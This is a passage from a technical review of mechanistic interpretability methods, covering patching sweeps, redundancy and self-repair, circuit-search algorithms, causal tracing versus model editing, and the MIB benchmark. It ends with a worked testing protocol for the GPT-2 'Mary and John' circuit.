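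| Arrangement | Noising one layer | Denoising one layer | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two layers is enough | 0 | 1 | Denoising, or noising both together |
| The behaviour needs both layers | 1 | 0 | Noising, or denoising both together |
| Twenty layers add 0.05 each | 0.05 | 0.05 | Larger blocks |
| Heads of +0.6 and −0.6 share a layer | 0 | 0 | Single heads |

No single sweep covers all four rows. Patching every layer and every head of GPT-2 small in both directions would take 2 × (12 + 144) = 312 passes per prompt pair, compared with 144 for patching every head in one direction.

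### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In the first three rows, redundancy corresponds to an OR gate, joint necessity to an AND gate, and additive contributions to an ADDER. A researcher can tell the gates apart by patching two components separately, then both at once, and comparing the effects.

Let $f(a,b)$ be the model's performance, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if components A and B have their clean values and 0 if they have corrupted ones. For denoising, the joint effect minus the two single effects is

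$$I_{\text{denoise}} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

Doing the same subtraction for noising, where an effect is a loss of performance, gives

$$I_{\text{noise}} = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(1,1) - f(0,0) = -I_{\text{denoise}}$$

With $f(1,1) = 1$ and $f(0,0) = 0$, the gates give these values:

| Gate | Performance with one clean component | Denoising interaction | Noising interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
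| AND | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A positive interaction therefore suggests joint necessity in denoising and redundancy in noising. Real components usually fall between these cases. If restoring either of two components alone gives a performance of 0.8, the denoising interaction is −0.6, so they are largely but not completely redundant.

Sweeping in both directions can still miss components once there are three of them. Suppose the behaviour works if A is clean, or if B and C are both clean. Noising any one component has no effect, because the behaviour still works through the others. Denoising finds A but not B or C, because restoring only one of those two isn't enough. B and C therefore score 0 in both sweeps, and any rule based on those scores would leave out their layers. To find them, the researcher has to corrupt A and repeat the noising sweep with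 A still corrupted. Corrupting either B or C then breaks the behaviour.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Real models contain arrangements like this, such as the backup name movers in the "Mary and John" circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of such heads as OR gates.

The comparison is only approximate, because main and backup heads do not contribute equally in an ordinary run. A backup head does little until the main head is disrupted, so its clean activation contains little that could restore the answer. Denoising should therefore reveal the main head but not the backup. To find the backup, a researcher can disable the main heads and look for others whose contribution increases. The backup head is usually in a later layer, where the disruption can affect its input, so a pipeline that selects only the main head's layer is likely to miss it.

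Backup heads also make the main heads look less important. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues on this kind of self-repair, which McGrath's team called the Hydra effect. It found that backups made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. If that contribution is $X$, removing the component lowers performance by only

$$X - 0.7X = 0.3X$$

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining effect is often still large enough to see. With a threshold of 0.1, however, a noising sweep would miss every component that has such a backup and contributes less than about 0.33. It could also rank layers wrongly. A layer that contributes 0.30 and has a backup would score 0.09, while one that contributes 0.15 and has no backup would score 0.15.

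Dividing every score by 0.3 would not correct this, because only some components have backups. Path patching is a better option for name movers because it stops later heads from responding. But it would understate the effect of heads that work by sending information to later heads, because it blocks that route too.

### Searching for sets of components

If components matter in combination, a researcher can search for a set instead of ranking them individually, but there are too many possible sets to test them all. Even in GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads, there are about $10^{19}$ ways to choose 14 of them.

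Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replaced this yes-or-no choice with a continuous one. Each component gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and its patched output is a mixture:

$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\, h_i + m_i\, h'_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the component's own output in the current run and $h'_i$ is its saved output from an altered prompt. A value of 0 leaves the component alone and a value of 1 patches it fully. Because small changes in $m_i$ cause small changes in the output, gradient descent can adjust all the numbers together. It minimises

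$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i (1 - m_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the effect that the researcher wants to make as large as possible. The second term keeps the set small. The third is largest when $m_i$ is 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1, so it pushes each number towards a definite choice. Every $m_i$ starts at 0.5, and both penalties grow during training. After each pass through the data, the method selects the components above 0.5 and stops once there are few enough.

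Most of the experiments concerned gender bias. The team compared the probabilities of two continuations of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype about a profession and one that doesn't. If patching changes the ratio of these probabilities from $r$ to $r'$, then $\ell = r'/r - 1$.

They compared their method with two simpler ones on one set of 44 prompts, using GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. The top-k method patches each head alone and takes the k best. The greedy method adds one head at a time, testing each remaining head together with those already chosen.

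| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.28 |
| Continuous | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 |

The continuous method was 1.76 times faster than top-k and 229 times faster than greedy search, and the sets of heads it chose were nearly as good as those from greedy search. The 229-fold speed-up depends on where the greedy search stops. Yan and colleagues timed the search until it had chosen 40% of the heads, which takes about 47,000 tests. Choosing 10% would take about 14,000 tests, so the continuous method would be roughly 67 times faster if it still took 1.56 minutes.

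Whether the continuous method is faster than top-k depends on the size of the model. Top-k was faster in the two smallest models, but in GPT-2 XL it took 29.38 minutes and the continuous method took 3.45. The continuous method also needs tuning, for which the team searched over values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. In GPT-2 medium, trying two settings would take longer than running top-k once.

Yan and colleagues state that their continuous method beat top-k for every model and set size in the tests on attention heads, but top-k did better in Llama-3.2-1B with 10% of the heads, where its effect was 0.450 and the continuous method's was 0.366. With 40%, the continuous method reached 2.449 while top-k fell to 0.366. Adding more heads with high individual scores made the top-k set worse, which can happen when a ranking ignores combinations of heads.

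### Are the interactions real?

To justify searching for sets of components, Yan and colleagues patched pairs of components in GPT-2 small and subtracted the two individual effects from the joint effect. For pairs of heads in layers 6, 8 and 9, the differences ranged from about −0.0004 to 0.005, which is small compared with the 0.105 effect of the most influential single head on the same dataset. For pairs of whole MLP layers on another dataset, the differences ranged from about −37 to 11.

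The choice of metric could explain much of the size of the MLP figures. Suppose patching layer A or layer B alone triples the ratio, so that $\ell$ is 2 for each. If the layers act independently, patching both multiplies the ratio by nine and $\ell$ is 8. The subtraction gives 8 − 2 − 2 = 4, which looks like a strong interaction, but when each continuation is a single token, patching both layers changes the logit difference by the sum of the two separate changes. In general, two components whose effects on the logits add exactly will show an interaction of $\ell_A \ell_B$ on a single prompt. Repeating the subtraction with $\log(1 + \ell)$ would remove this artefact.

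The same problem affects the searches over neurons. Using at most 5% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium, top-k reached an effect of about 103 and the continuous method reached about 68 million. In Vig and colleagues' worked example, replacing "nurse" with "man" in the prompt raised the ratio of "he" to "she" by a factor of only about 94. A few extreme prompts may dominate the average of 68 million. If they don't, the search has found a mixture of activations that changes the model's output far more than the altered prompt would, which is poor evidence of how the model normally works. Yan and colleagues set out to maximise an effect and had no known circuit to check their sets against.

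In another experiment, which bears more directly on layer selection, they used prompts such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =" to look for components that carry the values of the variables but not the choice of operation. They treated each MLP block as one component because otherwise the search selected almost only neurons. With a limit of ten components in LLaMA-13B, the method chose eight heads and two MLP blocks, spread over nine of the model's 40 layers. With 15 components in LLaMA-7B, it chose from 11 of 32 layers. Other sets of components might work as well, but a pipeline that kept only one or two layers could not have found either of these sets.

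### When the order of removal matters

Another way to find a set is to start with the whole model and test components one at a time, permanently removing those whose loss does little harm. This accounts for interactions, because each test is run with the earlier removals still in place, but the result can depend on the order in which components are tested.

In the earlier example with three components, the behaviour needs either A alone, or B and C together. If the search tests A first, it removes A because B and C are still there. It then has to keep both, so the final circuit is B and C. If it tests B first, it removes B, then C, and ends with A alone.

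van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found signs of this problem in a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding an equation that fits a set of data points. The model they studied, NeSymReS, writes an equation one symbol at a time from a vocabulary of about 20. They wanted to know which heads and MLP blocks in its encoder made it write a particular symbol, such as "sin". For each symbol they used 100 equations to find and evaluate circuits and another 400 to test whether the circuits generalised.

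Their method, PATCHES, draws many candidate circuits from a probability distribution, tests them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. It looks for the circuit $C$ with the lowest value of

$$|C| + 100 \sum_i \max(0, T_i - S_i(C))$$

where $|C|$ is the number of components, $S_i$ is a performance score and $T_i$ is the score required. Falling short by 0.05 therefore costs as much as including five extra components.

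They compared this with a greedy search that swept forwards and backwards through the model's layers, removing components until it could remove no more. The greedy circuits were larger overall but no more reliable. Two of them, one for "log" and one for "sin", failed on the 400 new equations, while the PATCHES circuits for the same settings passed.

Ranking components by their individual effects did much worse than PATCHES. For "sin", the pair started with every component patched and restored them in ranked order. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of its components restored to meet the required standard. PATCHES found a set of 57 components that put the right symbol among the model's top three choices every time. Even perfectly accurate individual scores would not have been enough to find that set.

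The circuits were still large, containing between 40% and 78% of the components. Van Breda and Acar suggest that a model with so few symbols has to distribute its computation across many components. With circuits this large, selecting a couple of layers would be a mistake. Only 13 of the 28 circuits passed every test, partly because some kinds of patching left the behaviour largely intact even when applied to every component.

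One circuit counted as successful in those tests gave "log" as the first choice on 66% of the new equations, compared with 31% for the full model. The paper defines a faithful circuit as one whose accuracy differs from the model's by at most 0.1, so this one should have failed. Its inclusion suggests that in practice the test rejected circuits only for losing accuracy. The improvement probably means that some of the excluded components work against "log", and a full account of the mechanism would have to include them.

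### Edge pruning

Edge pruning, which Gu and colleagues used after their gradient filter, also evaluates all its candidates together. It works on connections throughout the model, so researchers don't have to choose layers, and it can keep many weak connections if the circuit can't match the model's output without them. In Gu and colleagues' tests, it was more accurate than gradient scores alone but hundreds of times slower.

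Redundancy remains a problem because edge pruning favours small circuits. If two edges carry the same signal and either is enough to produce the behaviour, pruning tends to remove one of them. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour but leaves out half of the mechanism. A researcher could discover this by disabling the circuit in the full model and finding that the behaviour survives.

### Hierarchical extraction from attribution graphs

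A coarse-to-fine search does not have to use layers as its groups. In January 2026, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, proposed grouping features by how strongly they influence one another. Their method has five steps:

1. Learn a set of sparse features for each layer.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each feature influences those in the next layer, which gives a graph.
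3. Merge closely connected features into groups, then merge those groups into larger ones.
4. Start with the largest groups and use a small neural network to predict which of them belong to the circuit. Open the promising ones and repeat.
5. Remove the remaining features one at a time and drop those that make little difference.

A group can contain connected features from many layers, so the search can find a circuit that isn't concentrated in a few layers. Like a layer search, the method can still lose part of a circuit, because rejecting a group discards everything inside it. The last step removes features individually, so it can also discard one of a redundant pair.

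On arithmetic modulo 113 in GPT-2 small, the method reportedly took 180 seconds to find a circuit of 49 features that preserved 97% of the full model's accuracy. ACDC, the patching method that removes edges one at a time, took 2,340 seconds and reached 95%. In Llama-70B, the method's reported circuit had 347 features and preserved 82% of the model's accuracy. On a test of commonsense reasoning in Llama-7B, the reported circuit had 734 features and preserved 74%.

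These numbers are hard to trust. The paper lists an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small as taking 14,400 seconds (four hours). Even 50 features have more than $10^{15}$ possible subsets, so testing them all in that time would mean testing nearly 80 billion per second. The method learned 6,144 features for this model, so the baseline search cannot have been exhaustive.

The accuracy figures are also ratios, and the paper does not give the underlying accuracies. An ordinary GPT-2 is unlikely to be good at arithmetic modulo 113. If it answered 2% of the questions correctly, a circuit that answered 1.94% correctly would preserve 97% of its accuracy. The paper gives the time for Llama-70B as 28,400 seconds in one place and 28.4 hours in another, which differ by a factor of 3.6. The reference list credits Gu and colleagues' paper to three other people.

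Uddin and colleagues acknowledge some important limits. Their features leave out attention heads, although one of their tests asks which noun a pronoun refers to, a task in which attention probably matters a great deal. The features also fail to explain 15–20% of the variation in the model's activations. Grouping by influence is reasonable, but the results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

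### Cross-layer transcoders

The remaining approach changes the components. A transcoder is a network that approximates an MLP block using sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to several later layers. One feature can then represent a computation that would otherwise appear as small contributions in many layers.

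Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, a preprint from April 2026, used these transcoders to decide which features deserve a detailed analysis. They scored feature $f$ at token $t$ by adding up its estimated effects over every place $s$ that it writes to:

$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \left(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{h_s(t)} M$$

Here $\Delta a_f$ is the difference in the feature's activation between the clean and corrupted runs, $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector the feature writes at $s$ per unit of activation, and the last factor is the gradient of the output measure. If a feature writes to 20 layers and has an effect of 0.05 through each, its score is 1. This solves the diffusion problem when a single feature produces all 20 effects, but 20 separate features with effects of 0.05 each would still have low scores.

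The team tested the method on the "Mary and John" task in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. They compared it with patching each feature individually, which takes more than 4,000 forward passes per prompt, while their method takes one forward and one backward pass. The table gives the results for Llama. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, so lower is better. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the correct name.

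| Features kept | KL, individual patching | KL, gradient score | Faithfulness, gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 800 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

Individual patching did slightly better than the gradient ranking with 50 features but hardly improved after that. Only about 255 of roughly 4,200 active features per prompt had any measurable effect when patched alone, so the order of the rest was essentially random. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and compensation between features. The gradient ranking kept improving well beyond 255 features, which supports their explanation. If the remaining features had no effect only because their activations were the same in both runs, their gradient scores would also have been zero.

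They also tried to keep features that matter mainly in combination. They patched each feature near the cut-off together with eight of the features already selected, one pair at a time, and measured the interaction. Features with positive interactions moved up the ranking. One of these, a layer 0 feature that responds to words beginning with "J", had an interaction of +0.156 with a layer 5 feature for given names, so the two had more effect together than their separate effects would suggest. Its interaction with a layer 0 feature for "Jacob" was −0.375, which suggests that those two are largely redundant.

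With 50 features, this adjustment lowered the average KL divergence in Llama from 1.33 to 1.22, about what the unadjusted method achieved with 75. The difference is small compared with the standard deviation across prompts, which was about 0.6, but with 2,000 prompts it is unlikely to be due to chance. It shrank to 0.01 with 100 features and disappeared with 200.

Chen and colleagues describe needing 50 features instead of 75 as a 33% saving. They used one language model to describe each feature and another to check the description, at about $0.0235 per feature. The saving is therefore at most about $0.59 per prompt, before counting the extra patching. Interpreting only selected features saves much more, since 100 features cost about $2.35 per prompt and all the active ones cost $98.

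The team claims that the gradient method compresses the circuit 40-fold, because 100 features it selected matched the model's output as well as about 4,000 chosen at random. This comparison is weak because 4,000 is nearly every active feature in Llama, so random selection was bound to look inefficient.

The selected circuits were also incomplete. Chen and colleagues concentrated on circuits of up to 200 features because people struggle to understand larger ones. A 200-feature circuit recovered 43% of Llama's preference for the correct name and 55% of Gemma's. In Llama, it took 800 features to recover 76%.

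## Testing whether the selected layers contain the mechanism

Suppose a researcher concludes that layer 9 retrieves the capital and head 9.5 copies it to the last token. This implies that layer 9 affects the answer, that the selected parts are enough to produce it, and that they work as described. Each claim needs a separate test, because a layer can affect an answer without being enough to produce it, and the selected parts can produce it in a different way from the one described.

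| Claim | Main test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer affects the behaviour | Remove it, then remove comparable layers | The other layers do as much damage |
| The layer is sufficient | Keep it and corrupt everything else | The behaviour disappears |
| The description is correct | Predict the result of a new intervention | The prediction fails |

All three tests should use prompts that played no part in choosing the layer.

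### Removing, keeping and searching again

To judge the damage from removing a layer or a group of heads, the researcher needs the comparison missing from Pan's experiment, which is to remove many random sets of the same size. If $N$ is the number of random sets and $b$ is the number that do at least as much damage as the selected one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + N}$$

estimates how often a random choice would do as well. With 99 random sets, three of which match the selected one, p is 0.04. Random heads from the same layer test the fine stage's choice of heads, while random heads from other layers also test the coarse stage's choice of layer. A small effect is harder to interpret, because self-repair can hide the loss of an important head.

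A high recovery score from denoising doesn't show that the selected layers are sufficient, because the later layers still run normally and may perform part of the computation. For a stricter test, the researcher runs the clean prompt and replaces the output of every unselected component with its corrupted value. Only the selected components can then respond to the difference between the two prompts.

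If this test recovers only part of the behaviour, the researcher can restore the discarded layers one at a time. A large gain from restoring one layer means the coarse stage missed it. With two layers selected from a 12-layer model, the search needs only ten extra runs per prompt pair.

### Checking the description

A description can be wrong even when the researcher has found the right head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that experiments on heads and describes what they do, then compared its descriptions with those from six published circuit analyses. The descriptions differed for head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which earlier researchers had called a previous-token head. On 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label might fit the original task better than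 ordinary text, but the agent didn't find a consistent previous-token pattern in its own experiments either.

Agreement with published work isn't a reliable test either, because the agent may be recalling the published results. It used Claude Opus 4.1, which could list the heads in the "Mary and John" circuit and their roles without running any experiments. But the agent's descriptions became much less accurate when the team added heavy noise to the experimental results, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

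Haklay and colleagues instead tested whether heads thought to have the same role are interchangeable. They swapped the query-key matrices of two heads and, separately, their output-value matrices. If the heads do the same job, the model's predictions should hardly change. They used the average change as a distance between heads, then calculated a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads are closer to their own group than to other groups.

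Across five analyses, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups therefore capture some shared function, though their scores are far from 1. This test can show that two heads do similar work, but not what that work is. To learn what it is, the researcher needs to predict a particular answer, such as which name the model will give after the researcher moves a head's activation to another prompt.

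### Does causal tracing find the best layer to edit?

Editing a model's weights seems like a natural way to check a claim about location. If a model stores a fact in layer 6, changing the weights there should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues supported their causal tracing results this way with ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP block.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the two kinds of evidence agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and taking the highest score across tokens. They then used ROME at each of those layers to replace the true answer with a false one, and measured success as

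$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97 / 0.98 ≈ 0.99.

If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers with stronger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The team also measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

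| Information used to predict edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the researchers knew which layer they were editing, the tracing result added only 0.1 percentage points.

In this part of the experiment, ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7% figure may therefore mostly reflect poor results at the last layer.

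The follow-up experiments are more convincing because the choice of layer explained less of the variance, 58.5% on average, leaving more for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the answer it had given when the subject was noisy. They also trained it to give the true answer despite the noise, which closely resembles what tracing does. Across four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It helped most on the task that resembled tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results.

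The conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with success measured on paraphrased prompts. Restricting the analysis to facts with tracing effects concentrated in a few layers made almost no difference. All the tests used short factual statements and models of at most 6 billion parameters, so the relationship could differ for other behaviours or larger models.

### What a successful edit shows

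Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. Layers add their outputs to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 5 adds 5 to the logit for "Paris" and layer 15 contributes nothing. An edit that makes layer 15 add 8 to the logit for "Rome" will change the answer, even though removing layer 15 from the original model would have had no effect.

Makelov and colleagues' work on subspace patching suggests another explanation. They found that an edit to one MLP block can work through a direction the model doesn't normally use.

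A successful edit shows that changing those weights can control the answer. It doesn't show that the model stored the fact there, or that the chosen layer was better than the alternatives. To get evidence about location, a researcher would at least need to edit other layers too and check whether edits work better where the localisation result is stronger. A failed edit doesn't rule out the layer either, because the method may be unable to make the required change there.

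Hase and colleagues' results do not show that causal tracing is wrong, because tracing measures where information is available as the model processes a prompt, not where a change to the weights would work best. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with revealing the role of the last token of the subject's name. ROME works better on average when it targets that token.

Later work still uses causal tracing to guide edits. Yan and colleagues (ACL 2026) cite *Can editing LLMs inject harm?* by Canyu Chen and colleagues (2026) as evidence that tracing-guided editing can rival both fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new information in the prompt. That result would make tracing-guided editing useful, but it wouldn't answer Hase and colleagues, who had already found that ROME works very well at its usual layer. Answering them would require testing one editing method at many layers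 and showing, for individual facts, that it works better at the layers chosen by tracing.

Yan and colleagues also cite 2024 work that used causal mediation analysis to choose which components to change to reduce gender bias. Treating the reduction as evidence of where the bias comes from would require the same comparison with other components.

### Different circuits can do the same work

If a search selects layer 6 for prompts about capitals and layer 8 for prompts about languages, that doesn't show that the model uses two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference by searching for circuits repeatedly on the same task.

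In the copying task, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The team divided words into four bands by how often they appeared in the model's training data, and added a control condition that sampled from all four according to frequency. They ran ACDC's edge-by-edge search in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three searches per condition in each model gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

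The circuits passed the usual tests. Each outperformed 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

The circuits' structures also differed between frequency bands. The team measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small in all five models, between 0.013 and 0.032, but larger than sampling error would explain. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also tended to have more edges. Someone comparing only the circuit diagrams might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

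To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, then added the edges found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. In the largest model, these supposedly specialised edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and 73.3 on the others. The same number of random edges added 1 point. Across the five models, the average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the condition the edges came from.

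The team also tested the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions. In models above 70 million parameters, this larger shared core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuits. They left out the smallest model because it performed the original task poorly, which made the estimate unstable.

Even repeated searches with the same frequency band could give quite different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches, yet circuits performed about equally well on data from the other searches. The model may have several routes that can do the same task, and small differences between prompts may determine which of them ACDC keeps.

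To check that the test could detect an absence of broad transfer, the team also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. Depending on the cue, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or use a memorised mapping. Removing components directly showed that, in six models, attention heads were essential for copying and MLP blocks for the mapping. In those models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule. Adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

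A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement again found broad transfer between frequency bands. But both tasks were simple, and all the pretrained models came from one family. The copying test could also miss a specialised advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The results don't rule out specialised mechanisms in general, but they show that finding different circuits is not enough evidence for them.

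The equivalent test for a layer-based pipeline is to use the layers selected for capitals on prompts about languages, and vice versa. If both selections work equally well on both sets of prompts, the different layer numbers are weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

### The problem with keeping whole layers

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the result of a sufficiency test can depend heavily on how the researcher defines keeping a component. An edge-level test keeps only the connections selected by the search. A source-level test keeps all outgoing connections from every component that has at least one selected connection.

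They compared the tests using the edges common to all five conditions. In the largest model, accuracy was only about 12% when they kept just these edges. Keeping all the outgoing edges of the components they connect raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, to about 97%. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points.

The edge-level test showed that the strict core was incomplete, although the source-level test made it look nearly complete. These figures do not mean that accuracy is usually overstated by 85 points for a complete circuit. The full circuits in the largest model already averaged 88% accuracy on their own conditions, so they had much less room to improve.

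Keeping whole layers is even more permissive, because it includes every head and MLP block in each layer, even those the explanation doesn't mention. Suppose a researcher proposes that, in GPT-2 small, head 7.9 sends a signal to head 9.9. Keeping layers 7 and 9 also keeps 143 other head-to-head connections between those layers. If the model still gives the right answer, the layers may contain enough of the mechanism, but the proposed connection could be irrelevant.

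The researcher should therefore repeat the test with only the named heads, and then with only the named connections. Suppose the layers recover 0.95 of the behaviour, the heads 0.80 and the connections 0.30. The layers are nearly sufficient, but the proposed connections explain less than a third of the behaviour, and reporting only the 0.95 would hide this weakness in the explanation.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

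Researchers usually choose their own prompts, corruptions and metrics, which makes their methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that fixes these choices for four tasks: completing the "Mary and John" sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but final scores come from a private test set. For the "Mary and John" task, that set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

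The benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. The circuit track keeps part of the model and replaces the rest with values from a corrupted prompt. It measures faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the correct answers to the original and corrupted prompts, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything corrupted. If those three have logit differences of 7, 4 and −2, then $f$ is 9 / 6 = 1.5. The circuit prefers the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because it leaves out heads that work against it.

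Whether that is good depends on the researcher's aim, so Mueller and colleagues use two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the share of the model's edges in the circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits perform the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far they depart from the full model in either direction, so zero is best. Averaging over many circuit sizes prevents a method from scoring well because of one favourable cut-off.

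The track on variables starts with a claim about what the model represents, such as the position of the correct answer in a list. The researcher submits a location and a method for turning the activations there into features, such as distributed alignment search or a sparse autoencoder. The benchmark then patches the proposed feature between prompts and checks whether the answer changes as expected. This tests part of the description as well as the location. However, because of the subspace illusion, a successful patch doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature.

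In the original results, gradient-based scores and methods that optimise a mask did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published in November 2025, reports further results from a shared task based on the benchmark. Three teams contributed eight new circuit methods, and a fourth contributed two methods for finding variables. The table gives some of the circuit results for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small.

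| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | Not given |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Filtering unstable edges (Nikankin and colleagues) | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Averaging four methods (Mondorf and colleagues) | 0.03 | 2.43 |

Several methods already have a CMD so close to zero on this familiar task that there is little room for improvement. The newer methods were less consistent elsewhere. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, Nikankin and colleagues' method had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary edge attribution patching. According to the shared task's results, low-dimensional and non-linear projections improved methods for finding variables.

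The benchmark counts keeping a component as keeping all its outgoing edges, which puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CPR of 0.28 when it selected components and 1.20 when it selected edges. But selecting smaller units does not always produce better circuits. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, selecting components gave the best result, with a CPR of 1.87 against 1.22 for the best edge method.

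Most of these tests have no known answer to compare with. To provide one, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a specified circuit for the "Mary and John" task. The best method in the shared task's comparison ranked a true edge above a false one about 81% of the time (chance is 50%). A method that produces faithful circuits can therefore still make many mistakes about which edges the model uses.

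### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher studies the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, using corrupted prompts in which random names replace the first two. Zhang and Nanda identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 using this kind of corruption, so a layer sweep might well select layers 9 and 10. The researcher concludes that the heads in these layers detect which name appears only once and copy it to the output.

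The limits below are illustrative, but the researcher should set them before running the tests. Every step uses new names and sentence templates.

1. **Remove the selected layers.** Replace the attention outputs of layers 9 and 10 with their corrupted values, then do the same for all 45 pairs drawn from the other ten layers. If more than one of those pairs lowers the logit difference as much, the evidence that layers 9 and 10 are special is weak.
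2. **Keep only the selected layers.** Make a new corrupted prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary". Run the original prompt with the attention heads in the other ten layers held at their corrupted values, leaving the MLP blocks to run normally. Faithfulness below 0.8 counts against sufficiency.
3. **Search the discarded layers.** With the other layers still corrupted, restore one at a time. An increase of more than 0.2 in faithfulness means that the selection missed an important layer.
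4. **Test the description.** Keep only heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 instead of both whole layers. Then swap their output-value matrices with one another and with those of random heads. If swapping two of the supposed name-copying heads changes the output as much as a random swap, they probably don't share that role.

If the model consistently answered "John" in step 2, that would refute the conclusion. Based on Wang and colleagues' circuit, we should expect this result, because the corrupted S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 should direct the later heads away from "Mary" and towards "John". The search in step 3 should then point to layers 7 and 8. The researcher would have to withdraw the claim that layers 9 and 10 determine which name to give, but could still argue that their heads copy the name selected by earlier layers.
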